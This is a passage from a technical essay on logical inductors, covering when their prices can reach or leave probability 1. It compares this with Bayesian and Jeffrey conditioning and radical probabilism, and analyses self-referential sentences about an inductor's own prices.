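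If the seller were 20th on the list, the date would be day 6,291,456. In any realistic list the seller would come much later, and day 6 · 2^k would be far too late to matter in practice. Anyone who has the list and a program for the sequence can still compute the date. But no program can compute the corresponding date for near-certainty, which is the last day on which a refutable sentence costs more than 99 cents.

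### Prices just below 1

The seller can replace the amounts 2^(−n) with any amounts that a program can compute quickly and that have a finite sum. Using 1/n², for example, gives a bound on prices slightly below 1.

If the seller uses δ = 1/n² on day n, it sells a whole share at prices of 1 − 1/n² and above, and nothing below 1 − 2/n². Its total risk is at most 2 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about $3.29. From day 2 on, it earns at least 75 cents on each refutable sentence priced above 1 − 1/n². A logical inductor can therefore price refutable sentences in the sequence above 1 − 1/n² only finitely often. On day 1,000, this threshold is 0.999999.

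We can extend this to sentences that merely lack a proof so far. The seller now sells √n shares on day n, rounded down to a whole number. The risk on day n is at most 2√n/n², and the risks over all days still sum to less than $5.23. The seller's possible gains grow without limit, so for all but finitely many n, the price of an unsettled φ_n on day n is at most 1 − 1/n².

The argument fails with 1/n in place of 1/n². The seller then risks up to $2/n a day, which adds up to almost $29 over the first million days and keeps growing, so the seller may keep going deeper into debt. A cleverer trader probably couldn't do much better, because a reasonable market can keep making mistakes at about this price.

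### Mistakes at near-certainty can go on for ever

Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a market to be unable to predict a sequence using weightings. A weighting is, in effect, a rule for picking out members of the sequence. It gives each day a number between 0 and 1, which an efficient strategy computes from the market's prices so far, and these numbers must add up to infinity. A sequence of sentences, each either provable or refutable, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of theorems tends to p under every weighting. This means that no such rule can pick out members that are true more often, or less often, than the rest.

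If the truth values of the sentences φ_n are pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of φ_n on day n tends to p, by the theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the Ack(n,n)th digits of π, the price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 0.1. The price of each of these sentences eventually moves to 0 or 1, but only after the market can determine whether the sentence is true.

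In the proof, a trader buys φ_n whenever the price is clearly below p, holding at most one unsettled share at a time. The amounts it buys each day form a weighting, so about a proportion p of its shares pay out, and it profits on average. Provability induction is the special case in which every sentence is a theorem, since the proportion of theorems is then 1 under any weighting.

But a sequence can have frequency 1 and still contain infinitely many false sentences, as long as they become rare enough. Starting from n = 2, let φ_n be the sentence

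"the ⌈log10 n⌉ digits of π from place Ack(n,n) are not all 7",

where ⌈log10 n⌉ is the base-10 logarithm of n, rounded up. If the digits behave like random ones, a block of k digits is all 7s with probability 10^(−k).

| Days | Digits in each block | Number of sentences | Chance that each is false | Expected number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
| 11 to 100 | 2 | 90 | 1 in 100 | 0.9 |
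| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |

The number of blocks grows just fast enough to offset their increasing length, so each tenfold range of days brings 0.9 false sentences on average. We should expect 5.4 in the first million days and 90 in the first 10^100. If the digits are independent and random, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that there are infinitely many false sentences.

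The false sentences also become so rare that their proportion tends to 0 under every weighting that cannot foresee them. The sequence is therefore pseudorandom with frequency 1, and the price of φ_n on day n tends to 1. The price stays above 99 cents from some day on, and above 99.9 cents from some later day, yet false sentences keep appearing. A logical inductor would therefore make infinitely many mistakes at near-certainty. We infer this from the theorem by assuming that nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, an assumption nobody has proved.

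The market is not at fault for these mistakes. A trader that sold one share of each sentence at 99.9 cents for a million days would expect to gain about $5.40 from the false ones and lose a tenth of a cent on each of the nearly one million true ones, for a net loss of about $995. A better reasoner that couldn't compute the digits would also be nearly certain each time and occasionally wrong.

The market must still leave some room for error. The theorem does not set how quickly the price approaches 1, but by the argument with 1/n², the price of a false member can exceed 1 − 1/n² only finitely often. The chance that φ_n is false lies between 1/(10n) and 1/n, so a price equal to the chance that φ_n is true would stay well below that limit. If we doubled the length of every block, the chance of falsehood would fall to about 1/n² or less, and the expected number of false sentences in the whole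 sequence would be 0.1. Failures that rare do not normally recur for ever, so the price can safely approach 1 that fast.

Near-certain mistakes are also limited in how often they can occur. An efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory decides may contain infinitely many whose price on day n exceeds 99 cents. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to 99% or more, with prices close to the 99-cent threshold counted in part. Garrabrant and colleagues call this recurring calibration.

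If the proportion of true sentences never settles, it is only guaranteed to return repeatedly to about 99% or more, and it can look bad in between. "Logical Induction" gives an example of an unsettled proportion, with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain Ackermann digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. Someone who cannot predict the digit should price each sentence at 50 cents, and a logical inductor learns to do so, by a stronger version of the paper's theorem. But after a billion true sentences in a row, those prices would look far too low, and after a trillion false ones they would look far too high.

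### What more computing time would change

Whether a sequence is unpredictable depends on the predictor. The online post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows this with two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic. The nth sentence in its sequence is true exactly when the first inductor's price for that sentence on day n is below 50 cents. The first inductor's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. The second inductor is built so that traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices can't exploit it, so its prices approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

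Near-certain mistakes about blocks of 7s depend on computing time in the same way. If we built an inductor to withstand traders that can compute the digits around place Ack(n,n) on day n, its prices for the false sentences would tend to 0, so its near-certain mistakes about this sequence would end, though there would be other sequences it couldn't predict.

Computing time also determines which sequences the seller can trade. If the nth sentence takes 2^n steps to write down, no polynomial-time trader can sell it on day n, but one can sell it later. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a logical inductor's prices on days 2^(2^n) form a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit.

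The seller's argument then works for any sequence that a program can write down in exponential time, so a logical inductor can be certain of a refutable φ_n on day 2^(2^n) for only finitely many n. The delay is long: the fifth of these days is day 4,294,967,296, and the sixth is about day 1.8 × 10^19. None of these arguments restricts a sentence's price until some trader can write the sentence down in time.

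## Why updating by conditioning can never leave probability 1

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence. A reasoner who learns E replaces her probability for each claim φ with her earlier probability for φ given E:

P_new(φ) = P(φ | E) = P(φ and E) / P(E).

If a reasoner is certain of φ and updates by conditioning, she stays certain of φ whatever she learns. A logical inductor's prices can move away from 1 because they don't change by conditioning.

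### The trap

Suppose P(φ) = 1, so that P(not φ) = 0. The claim "E and not φ" can't be more probable than "not φ", so its probability is also 0. P(φ and E) therefore equals P(E), and their ratio, which is the probability of φ after conditioning on E, is 1. This holds for every E with positive probability. Since φ still has probability 1 after the update, the same argument applies to the next piece of evidence.

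Conditioning can greatly lower a probability that starts just below 1. Suppose a mathematician gives a published theorem one chance in a million of being false. She then finds ten independent warning signs, each ten times as likely if the theorem is false than if it is true. Together they multiply the odds that it is false by 10^10, from about one to a million to about 10,000 to one. If she had started with probability 1 that the theorem is true, the odds that it is false would have been zero, and multiplying them by 10^10 would have left them at zero.

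Evidence that contradicts a certainty doesn't help either. If she is certain of Goldbach's conjecture, she gives probability 0 to "10^40 + 2 is not a sum of two primes". If she then found that this was true, updating on it would mean dividing zero by zero, so the formula would not give her a new probability for the conjecture.

Conditioning also produces certainties, since P(E | E) = 1. An editor who misreads a referee's report as recommending acceptance, and conditions on that, becomes certain that it does. If she looks again and sees the word "reject", further conditioning cannot lower her probability that the report recommends acceptance.

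A reasoner can also be certain of something false because her list of hypotheses omits the true one. In *Radical Probabilism*, an online essay on alternatives to conditioning, Demski (2020) imagines a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads a third of the time, and that it does so two thirds of the time. The reasoner gives each a probability of one half, but the coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, she is still certain that one of the two hypotheses is right, although this result is more than 10^255 times as likely with a fair coin as under either of them.

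Demski uses the example to show that the reasoner's probabilities never settle. Whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, each hypothesis has probability one half, and the next toss moves it to one third or two thirds. With a fair coin the counts are equal infinitely often, so these jumps never stop. In a logical inductor, however, the probability of every sentence converges.

### Cromwell's rule

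The usual remedy is never to reach probability 1, advice known as Cromwell's law or Cromwell's rule. Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Garrabrant and colleagues extend it to logic by requiring that a reasoner not give a sentence probability 0 or 1 until someone has proved or disproved it. They trace this requirement to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

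Logical inductors break the extended rule and satisfy only the weaker requirement that beliefs without a proof should not stay at 0 or 1 forever. The two requirements are equivalent for someone who updates by conditioning, because once a probability reaches 1, conditioning can never change it.

Conditioning on an observation gives it probability 1, so anyone who updates this way breaks Cromwell's rule at the first update unless the observation was a logical truth.

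Continuous quantities cause a second difficulty. At most ten exact values of an asteroid's speed can each have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have a probability of a hundredth or more, and so on. Almost all possible values must therefore have probability 0, so the astronomer assigns probability 1 to each of them being wrong. Here probability 1 means only that she thinks the alternative is vanishingly unlikely, and she would be foolish to treat it as impossible.

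### Jeffrey conditioning

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that observation often makes nothing certain. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) discusses Jeffrey's best-known example, in which someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Her probability that the cloth is green rises from 30% to 70%, while blue falls from 30% to 25% and violet from 40% to 5%. Jeffrey doubted that any sentence could capture the exact quality of what she saw, so she has nothing to condition on.

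His rule lets her work out her other probabilities from the new ones for the colours. If the alternatives are E_1, E_2, …, E_k, then for any claim B,

P_new(B) = P_new(E_1) · P(B | E_1) + … + P_new(E_k) · P(B | E_k).

Suppose she thinks the cloth has an 80% chance of selling tomorrow if it is green, 40% if it is blue and 10% if it is violet. Before the inspection, the chance of a sale was 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 40%. Afterwards it is 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.005 = 66.5%. If the probability of one colour rose to 100%, the rule would be the same as ordinary conditioning.

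Jeffrey's rule helps a reasoner avoid becoming certain of new things, but it can't remove a certainty the reasoner already has. If P(φ) = 1 and each alternative E_i had positive probability before the update, then P(φ | E_i) = 1 for every i. The new probability of φ is a weighted average of these values, so it is also 1.

She might try to lower the probability of φ directly, by taking "φ" and "not φ" as the alternatives and moving 5% to "not φ". The rule then requires P(B | not φ), which is zero divided by zero. In the candlelight example, suppose she had been certain that the cloth was not violet, but now gives violet a probability of 5%. Green and blue contribute 66 percentage points to the chance of a sale, and violet could add anything from 0 to 5, so her old probabilities do not determine the new chance of a sale.

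The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to represent uncertain evidence as a factor by which the reasoner multiplies her odds. This method fails for the simpler reason that odds of zero multiplied by any factor are still zero.

### Living without certainty, or learning to lose it

Jeffrey's answer was to do without certainty about empirical matters, a view he called radical probabilism. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's slogan that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

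Jeffrey still accepted conditioning in some cases. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* gives two conditions under which it is appropriate: experience must make some proposition certain, and it must leave the reasoner's conditional beliefs unchanged. Philosophers call the second condition rigidity.

Other philosophers allow certainty and add a rule for losing it. Their proposals are easier to compare if we give the editor's beliefs numbers. Before she opens the report, she thinks acceptance and rejection are equally likely. She gives the proof a 95% chance of being correct if the referee accepts it and 20% if he rejects it, so its overall probability is 57.5%. After misreading the report, she is certain that the referee accepted the proof and gives it a 95% chance of being correct.

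In Isaac Levi's view, a person is certain of what she currently takes for granted, and she can stop taking it for granted. The editor removes "accept" from her certainties and recalculates her probabilities from the rest, so her probability for the proof returns to 57.5%. She can then add "reject", which lowers it to 20%.

Michael Titelbaum's rule compares a person's probabilities at any two times. Her earlier probabilities, conditional on everything she has since become certain of, must equal her later probabilities, conditional on everything she has since stopped being certain of. Suppose the editor comes to doubt her reading of the report and becomes certain of nothing new. Her probability for the proof, conditional on "accept", must still be 95%. She is now certain of the same things as before she opened the report, so her unconditional probability for the proof must return to 57.5%.

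Another approach uses Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory of probability, which allows conditional probabilities given events of probability 0. The editor could then condition on "reject" even while she is certain of "accept". But her other probabilities at that point are consistent with any value for the proof's chances given "reject". She gets 20% only if she has kept that number from before her mistake, so this approach also needs a form of rigidity.

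All three accounts require the editor to use something besides her current probabilities, such as a record of what she would have believed without the mistake. They also assume that her probabilities are coherent. A reasoner who is still working out logical implications doesn't meet either condition very well, because she may never have had a sensible earlier opinion to return to.

### Which assumptions force conditioning

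Demski takes up radical probabilism because of logical uncertainty, which apparently did not motivate Jeffrey. His essay lists five assumptions behind the view that every rational change of belief is made by conditioning. Radical probabilism keeps two of them, and logical induction weakens one of those two.

| Assumption | Radical probabilism | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs change over time | keeps it | keep it |
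| Beliefs at any one time obey the laws of probability | keeps it | obey them only approximately until the limit |
| Only observations give reasons to change beliefs | drops it | drop it |
| An observed proposition gets probability 1 | drops it | need not price a theorem at 1 when its proof appears |
| Probabilities conditional on the observed proposition stay the same | drops it | need not keep them the same |

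Suppose the reasoner observes A on day n + 1. Since A now has probability 1, her new probability for any B equals her new probability for B given A. By rigidity, that equals her old probability for B given A. She has therefore updated by Bayesian conditioning, and if only observations can change her beliefs, she always updates this way.

Someone who thinks about a mathematical question overnight may have better beliefs in the morning without having observed anything. In Demski's example, a quick test makes it very likely, but not certain, that a number is prime. The reasoner then has good grounds to raise her probability that it is prime, and she could have done so earlier if she had thought faster. Describing this as conditioning on the output of a computation requires her to have had a sensible probability for every possible output, and for everything else given that output, before she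 did the work.

Yablo argues that people often have reason to break rigidity. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. Conditioning on that gives a probability of 1/3 that both did. But suppose you learned it by seeing the coin on the left land heads, without knowing whose it was, while the other coin was still in the air behind a curtain. The probability of two heads should then be 1/2. You are certain in both cases that at least one coin landed heads, but in the second you have also changed your views on how that came to be true.

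A Bayesian can reply that you saw more than "at least one landed heads", so you should condition on "the left coin landed heads". That gives 1/2, so this case alone is no reason to give up conditioning. Yablo gives harder cases, such as two glimpses of heads that may or may not be of the same coin. There, a Bayesian would need to condition on a sentence too complicated for anyone to state, let alone have an opinion about in advance.

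Breaking rigidity in this way doesn't lower an old certainty, though. Yablo builds on Jeffrey's weighted average, and any average of old conditional probabilities gives 1 to a claim that already had probability 1. Even Demski, who allows a rational reasoner to change her mind in almost any way overnight, doesn't let a probability of 0 become positive. When φ has probability 1, "not φ" has probability 0, so this also rules out any fall from 1.

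### A sure loss across time

The main argument for conditioning is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept bets that together lose money, a Dutch book spread over time. Huttegger calls the underlying requirement dynamic consistency and treats it as one of the two main aspects of Bayesian learning.

Suppose a reasoner gives E a probability of 50%, and H a probability of 80% given E, but plans to move to only 60% for H if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows her plan makes three bets with her:

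- He sells her, for 80 cents, a bet that pays $1 if H is true, with her money back if E is false.
- He sells her, for 10 cents, a bet that pays 20 cents if E is true.
- If E turns out to be true, he buys a $1 bet on H from her at her new price of 60 cents.

| Bookmaker's result | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, with refund | 0 | −20 cents | +80 cents |
| Bet on E | +10 cents | −10 cents | −10 cents |
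| Later purchase of H | 0 | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Total | +10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents |

She considers each bet fair when she makes it, but she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If she had planned to move to 90% instead, he would have taken the other side of both bets on H and sold her a bet on E half as large, and he would have been certain to gain 5 cents.

Demski replies that the bookmaker has to know which side of the bets to take. An ordinary Dutch book shows that a person's beliefs are at fault because a bookmaker can profit from them without knowing anything she doesn't. In this argument, the bookmaker also needs to know how she will update. If she knows this too, the argument is sound, and her update should be rigid. If neither of them knows, the bookmaker can't choose his bets.

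A logical inductor can follow a fixed algorithm and still be unable to compute today what its prices will be next year, because often the only way to find the output of a long computation is to run it.

A reader of the essay pointed out that a bookmaker with a bigger computer could work out the reasoner's future beliefs and exploit her. Demski answers that logical induction only counts bookmakers whose strategies run in polynomial time. The reasoner must prevent these bookmakers from making unlimited amounts of money, even with strategies that don't guarantee a profit.

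Every computable reasoner needs some protection like the time limit, including those who update by conditioning, not only logical inductors. A bookmaker who can run a reasoner's program in advance can always find sentences that are true exactly when the reasoner gives them less than 50%, and bet accordingly. So no computable standard of rationality can require a reasoner to withstand every opponent with more computing time and more information.

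A bookmaker can profit without risk from a reasoner whose probability falls from 1, even if he can't predict the fall. While she is certain of φ, he sells her a share for a dollar that pays a dollar if φ is true. He owes at most the dollar he received, so he can't lose. If her probability later drops to 90%, he buys the share back for 90 cents and keeps 10 cents. Demski's exception for probabilities of 0 is therefore reasonable if a bookmaker's riskless gain is enough to show that a reasoner is irrational.

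The logical induction criterion is weaker, because it rules out only unlimited gains. A trader that sells a thousand shares of φ at a dollar, the day before the price drops to 90 cents, makes only $100. A logical inductor can therefore lower the probability of φ from 1 and still satisfy the criterion.

### Conditional prices in a logical inductor

A logical inductor doesn't find tomorrow's prices by conditioning today's on the theorems proved overnight. It sets each day's prices afresh so that traders can't exploit them. It does have conditional prices, which say what φ would be worth if ψ were true. On each day n, Garrabrant and colleagues define

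P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ) if P_n(φ and ψ) < P_n(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The second clause handles prices that aren't yet consistent with each other. If the market on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the ratio would be 1,200%, so the definition gives 1 instead. The clause also applies when ψ has a price of 0. The price of "φ and ψ" can't be below 0, so every sentence then has a conditional price of 1, including φ, "not φ" and "1+1≠2". Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is nonstandard and adopt it for convenience. They suggest that a reader who wants a justification may think of the principle that anything follows from a contradiction.

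The conditional prices on such a day are useless, because a trader could sell one share of φ and one of "not φ" for a total of $2 and owe only $1. A Bayesian who gave ψ probability 0 could no longer reason about what follows from ψ. But by the theorem mentioned earlier, closure under conditioning, the conditional prices still form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added.

If ψ is consistent with the theory, the spoiled days don't matter. By non-dogmatism, the limit price of ψ is positive, so its price can be 0 on only finitely many days. Changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor (closure under finite perturbations).

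On the remaining days, a trader can reproduce any conditional bet in the original market. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 1 cent and ψ costs 2 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 50 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells half a share of ψ. The purchase costs 1 cent and the sale brings in 1 cent, so the trades have no net cost.

| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | Half share of ψ sold | Result |
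|---|---|---|---|
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ true, φ true | +$1 | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| ψ true, φ false | 0 | −50 cents | −50 cents |

This is a bet on φ at 50 cents that is called off if ψ is false. So a trader that made unlimited profits from the conditional prices could make them from the original prices too, and the original market doesn't allow that. To copy the bets, the trader has to divide by the price of ψ, which is safe because that price eventually stays above a fixed positive number.

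If the theory refutes ψ, the theorem is vacuous. Once the refutation appears, no plausible world makes ψ true, so there is no world in which a trader could keep getting richer, and any market would meet the criterion.

The theorem also covers infinitely many assumptions. If ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, … is an efficiently computable sequence, then conditioning a logical inductor on the first n members together on day n gives a logical inductor over the theory with all of them added. So an inductor over pure logic becomes one over Peano arithmetic if we condition on one more Peano axiom each day.

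If the assumptions are consistent with the theory, a price of 0 for the growing conjunction also spoils only finitely many days, even though the conjunction is a different sentence every day. Uniform non-dogmatism implies that the limit prices of these conjunctions are all above a single positive number ε. A version of the persistence of knowledge theorem then implies that the price of the nth conjunction on day n is above ε/2 from some day on.

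The universal semimeasure lacks this advantage. It is an idealised predictor of bit sequences that combines all computable ways of predicting them and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Suppose we try to get beliefs about arithmetic from it by listing all sentences, treating their truth values as a bit sequence, and conditioning on one more Peano axiom each day. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the probability the semimeasure gives to the axioms so far must shrink towards 0 as more are added, so its conditional probabilities may misbehave. If that probability stayed above some positive number, a program that makes random choices would have a positive chance of writing out a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible.

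## Sentences about the inductor's own certainty today

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so a theory that can describe programs can also describe the prices. Some of the theory's sentences are about whether the inductor is certain of something, and the inductor has to price those too. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 1. Its price gets arbitrarily close to 1 but equals 1 on at most finitely many days.

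### Prices as facts of arithmetic

A theory can represent computable functions if, for every computable function f, it has a formula such that f(n) = y exactly when the theory proves that y is the only number satisfying the formula for n. Peano arithmetic can do this. An inconsistent theory can't, because it would prove that every y is the only such number.

A market is computable by definition, and its prices are rational numbers. Once we number the sentences, the price of a given sentence on a given day is a computable function of whole numbers, so the theory has a formula for it. To write the sentence "P_n(φ) > 0.7", we only need to write out that formula, which is quick even if computing the price would take centuries.

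Every sentence of this kind is either a theorem or refutable, and we can find out which by running the inductor up to day n. If the price is 3/4, the theory can follow the same computation to prove "P_n(φ) = 3/4", and therefore "P_n(φ) > 0.7". If the price is 2/3, the theory refutes "P_n(φ) > 0.7". We can check whether a price is exactly 1 in the same way.

No program can decide whether a limit price is 1, because the limit price of φ is 1 exactly when φ is a theorem, and no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

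The deductive process may not prove a fact about day n's prices until long after day n. If D_n contains the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, a proof that follows the market's computation step by step will usually be far too long for the theorem to be in D_n. The inductor then has to price statements about today's prices before the deductive process settles them.

### How well an inductor knows today's price

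The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and, for each day, two probabilities a_n and b_n. An efficient strategy must be able to compute these bounds, and they may vary continuously with the market's prices so far. Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". For every efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers δ_n that tends to 0, there is a sequence of positive rational numbers ε_n, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

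- if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n
- if P_n(φ_n) ≤ a_n − δ_n or P_n(φ_n) ≥ b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n

Suppose the bounds are always 0.6 and 0.7, and δ_n = 1/n. On day 100 the margin is 0.01.

| Price of φ_100 on day 100 | "The price is between 0.6 and 0.7" | Guarantee for the price of that statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | true | above 1 − ε_100 |
| 0.605 | true | none |
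| 0.595 | false | none |
| 0.55 | false | below ε_100 |

By day 10,000 the margin is 0.0001, and the theorem covers all four of these prices. But it gives no rate at which ε_n shrinks, and it guarantees nothing on days when ε_n is 1 or more.

The proof relies on traders being able to see today's price of φ_n, which tells them whether ψ_n is true without running the market's program. A trader can buy ψ_n only when the price of φ_n lies between the bounds, with the amount rising to a whole share at a distance δ_n inside them. Whenever it buys, ψ_n is a theorem, so the shares will pay out. If ψ_n stayed cheap on infinitely many such days, a trader could exploit the market. The second half follows from a trader that sells ψ_n when the price of φ_n is outside the bounds.

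The margin δ_n is there because trades must be continuous. No trader can switch from selling to buying at exactly 0.6, so the theorem doesn't cover prices very close to a bound. We can make δ_n shrink as fast as 2^(−n), but it can never be zero. In this sense, a logical inductor's beliefs about its own price are accurate only to within a shrinking margin.

The margin δ_n matters most for certainty. To apply the theorem to the sentence "the price of φ_n is below 1", we set the upper bound b_n to 1. The second half of the theorem then applies at the upper end only if the price of φ_n is at least 1 + δ_n, which is impossible because prices never exceed 1. So when the price of φ_n is exactly 1, the theorem doesn't imply that "the price of φ_n is below 1" has a low price.

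An inductor can still learn that it is certain of a sentence if its certainty follows a regular pattern. If a market prices "1+1=2" at exactly 1 every day from day 50, then "today's price of '1+1=2' is below 1" is refutable every day from then on. By provability induction, the price the market gives that day's version of the statement tends to 0.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should also know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, partly because it is unclear where the regress should stop. With fixed bounds such as 0.6 and 0.7, the sentences ψ_n form an efficiently computable sequence, so we can apply the same argument to their prices. On days when the price of ψ_n is clearly above 0.9, the price of "P_n(ψ_n) > 0.9" tends to 1. We can repeat this any fixed number of times, though each further level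 may take longer to become reliable.

The inductor's expected value for today's price also approaches the price itself. On day n, the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". If X is a price of 0.63, seven of the ten sentences are true on day 10, and accurate prices for them would average 0.7. On day 100, 63 of the 100 sentences are true, and the average would be 0.63.

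### Sentences that deny having a high price

The classical liar paradox uses a sentence that denies its own truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives the example "ULiar is not true", where ULiar names that sentence. The sentence is therefore true if and only if it is not true.

A sentence about its own price leads to no such contradiction. Fix a rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a general method for constructing self-referential sentences, gives an efficiently computable sequence of sentences for which the theory proves that

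the nth sentence is true if and only if its price on day n is below p.

Any price below p makes the sentence true and is therefore too low, while any other price makes it false and is therefore too high. The 50-cent sentence that showed why trades must be continuous has the same problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p, a result they call paradox resistance. Take p = 0.8. If the price were below 0.75 infinitely often, a trader that bought only below 0.8 would always be buying theorems, at a profit of more than 20 cents a share. If the price were above 0.85 infinitely often, a trader that sold only above 0.8 would always be selling refutable sentences for more than 80 cents. Neither can happen with a logical inductor, so the price eventually stays between 0.75 and 0.85. The same argument works for any narrower band around 0.8.

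Both traders have to phase in their orders near 0.8, since abrupt switches can leave the market with no stable price. The existence proof for logical inductors uses an adjustment rule to find stable prices. The rule adds the number of shares the traders want to buy to the price, or subtracts the number they want to sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the traders either make no trade or can only buy at a dollar or sell at zero, so they can't profit.

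If a trader switched abruptly at 0.8 from buying one share to selling one, the rule would move every price below 0.8 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so it would leave no price unchanged. If the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged, even for many sentences at once.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a woman whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at exactly 10 o'clock tomorrow, she will give this same claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident that she will, her probability should fall, and if she becomes confident that she won't, it should rise. Her probability ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

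The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%. This is because the prices tend to 0.8 and, by a theorem called recurring unbiasedness, the average difference between the prices and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The price of each sentence later moves to 0 or 1, because anyone with enough time can compute what its price was on day n.

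### A sentence that denies its own certainty

The paradox resistance theorem doesn't cover p = 1. We can derive what happens there from earlier results. Let χ_n be a sentence for which the theory proves that

χ_n is true if and only if the price of χ_n on day n is below 1.

If the price of χ_n on day n is 1, the theory can prove this by following the computation, so it refutes χ_n. If the price is below 1, the theory proves that instead, and χ_n is a theorem. The diagonal lemma again makes the sequence efficiently computable, and along such a sequence a logical inductor assigns a price of exactly 1 to refutable sentences only finitely often. So there is a day N such that, for every n > N, the price of χ_n on day n is below 1 and χ_n is a theorem.

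Provability induction requires a sequence made up entirely of theorems, so we replace the first N members with "1+1=2", which doesn't affect the limit. The price of χ_n on day n therefore tends to 1, but it never equals 1 after day N. So the inductor correctly becomes nearly certain that it is not certain of χ_n.

The earlier bound for unsettled sentences limits how quickly the price can approach 1 if the proofs come late. From some day on, the price of χ_n on day n is at most 1 − 1/n² unless the deductive process has already settled χ_n.

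For some inductors, the proofs come early. An example is the version of the algorithm that accepts only price lists with every price below 1. A short argument about the program shows that it never outputs a price of 1, so the theory proves every χ_n and the generalisation that they are all true. For another inductor, the theory might prove each χ_n after day N but not the generalisation. By non-dogmatism, the limit price of the generalisation would then be below 1.

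The sentence χ_n restricts the price only on day n. The inductor can be certain of χ_n on day n + 1, when it amounts to a true statement about the previous day. It can also be certain of χ_n on day n − 1 if χ_n has already been proved, but it must then lower the price below 1 on day n, even though its earlier certainty was not a mistake.

If such a fall happened for every n, the falls would have to be small. A trader could sell a share of χ_n for a dollar on day n − 1, buy it back on day n and keep the difference, without risking a loss. If the falls were 1/n, the trader's profits would grow without limit and it would exploit the market, whereas falls of 1/n² would add up to less than two dollars.

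For the reverse sentence, let τ_n be true exactly when its price on day n is 1. A price of 1 would then make τ_n a theorem, and any lower price would make it refutable. But a logical inductor can be certain of unsettled members of the sequence only finitely often. So if the deductive process never settles τ_n by day n, the price of τ_n on day n is below 1 for all large enough n. Those τ_n are all refutable, and their prices on day n tend to 0.

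### Thresholds below 1

When the threshold is 1/2, the inductor's probabilities fall on both sides of it infinitely often. If only finitely many of the sentences were false, the proportion of true ones would tend to 1 and couldn't keep returning to about 1/2. By the same reasoning, infinitely many are true.

| | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 0.999 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on day n tends to | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 |
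| False sentences | infinitely many | infinitely many | finitely many |
| Proportion of true sentences | keeps returning to about 50% | keeps returning to about 99.9% | tends to 100% |

The difference comes from how much a seller risks. A trader selling at 50 cents must also sell slightly below that price, where the sentence is true and the trader loses slightly more than 50 cents a share. Near a price of 1, the seller described earlier can keep trying forever while risking less than a dollar in total.

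If any price of 0.999 or more counted as certainty, the inductor would be wrongly certain infinitely often, whereas its mistakes at a price of exactly 1 eventually stop. The sentence "this sentence's price today is below 0.999" is false on infinitely many days, and on each of those days its price is at least 0.999.

### Certainty in every theorem

Provability induction guarantees that, along any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. No logical inductor has the stronger property that, for every such sequence, this price equals 1 from some day on. Its own χ_n are all theorems after day N, and each has a price below 1 on day n.

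Any computable market, however it sets prices, has its own version of χ_n. On day n it must either give a refutable sentence a price of 1 or give a theorem a price below 1. A logical inductor makes the first error on only finitely many days, so it must make the second on every day after those. If the price is close to 1, the second error is very small.

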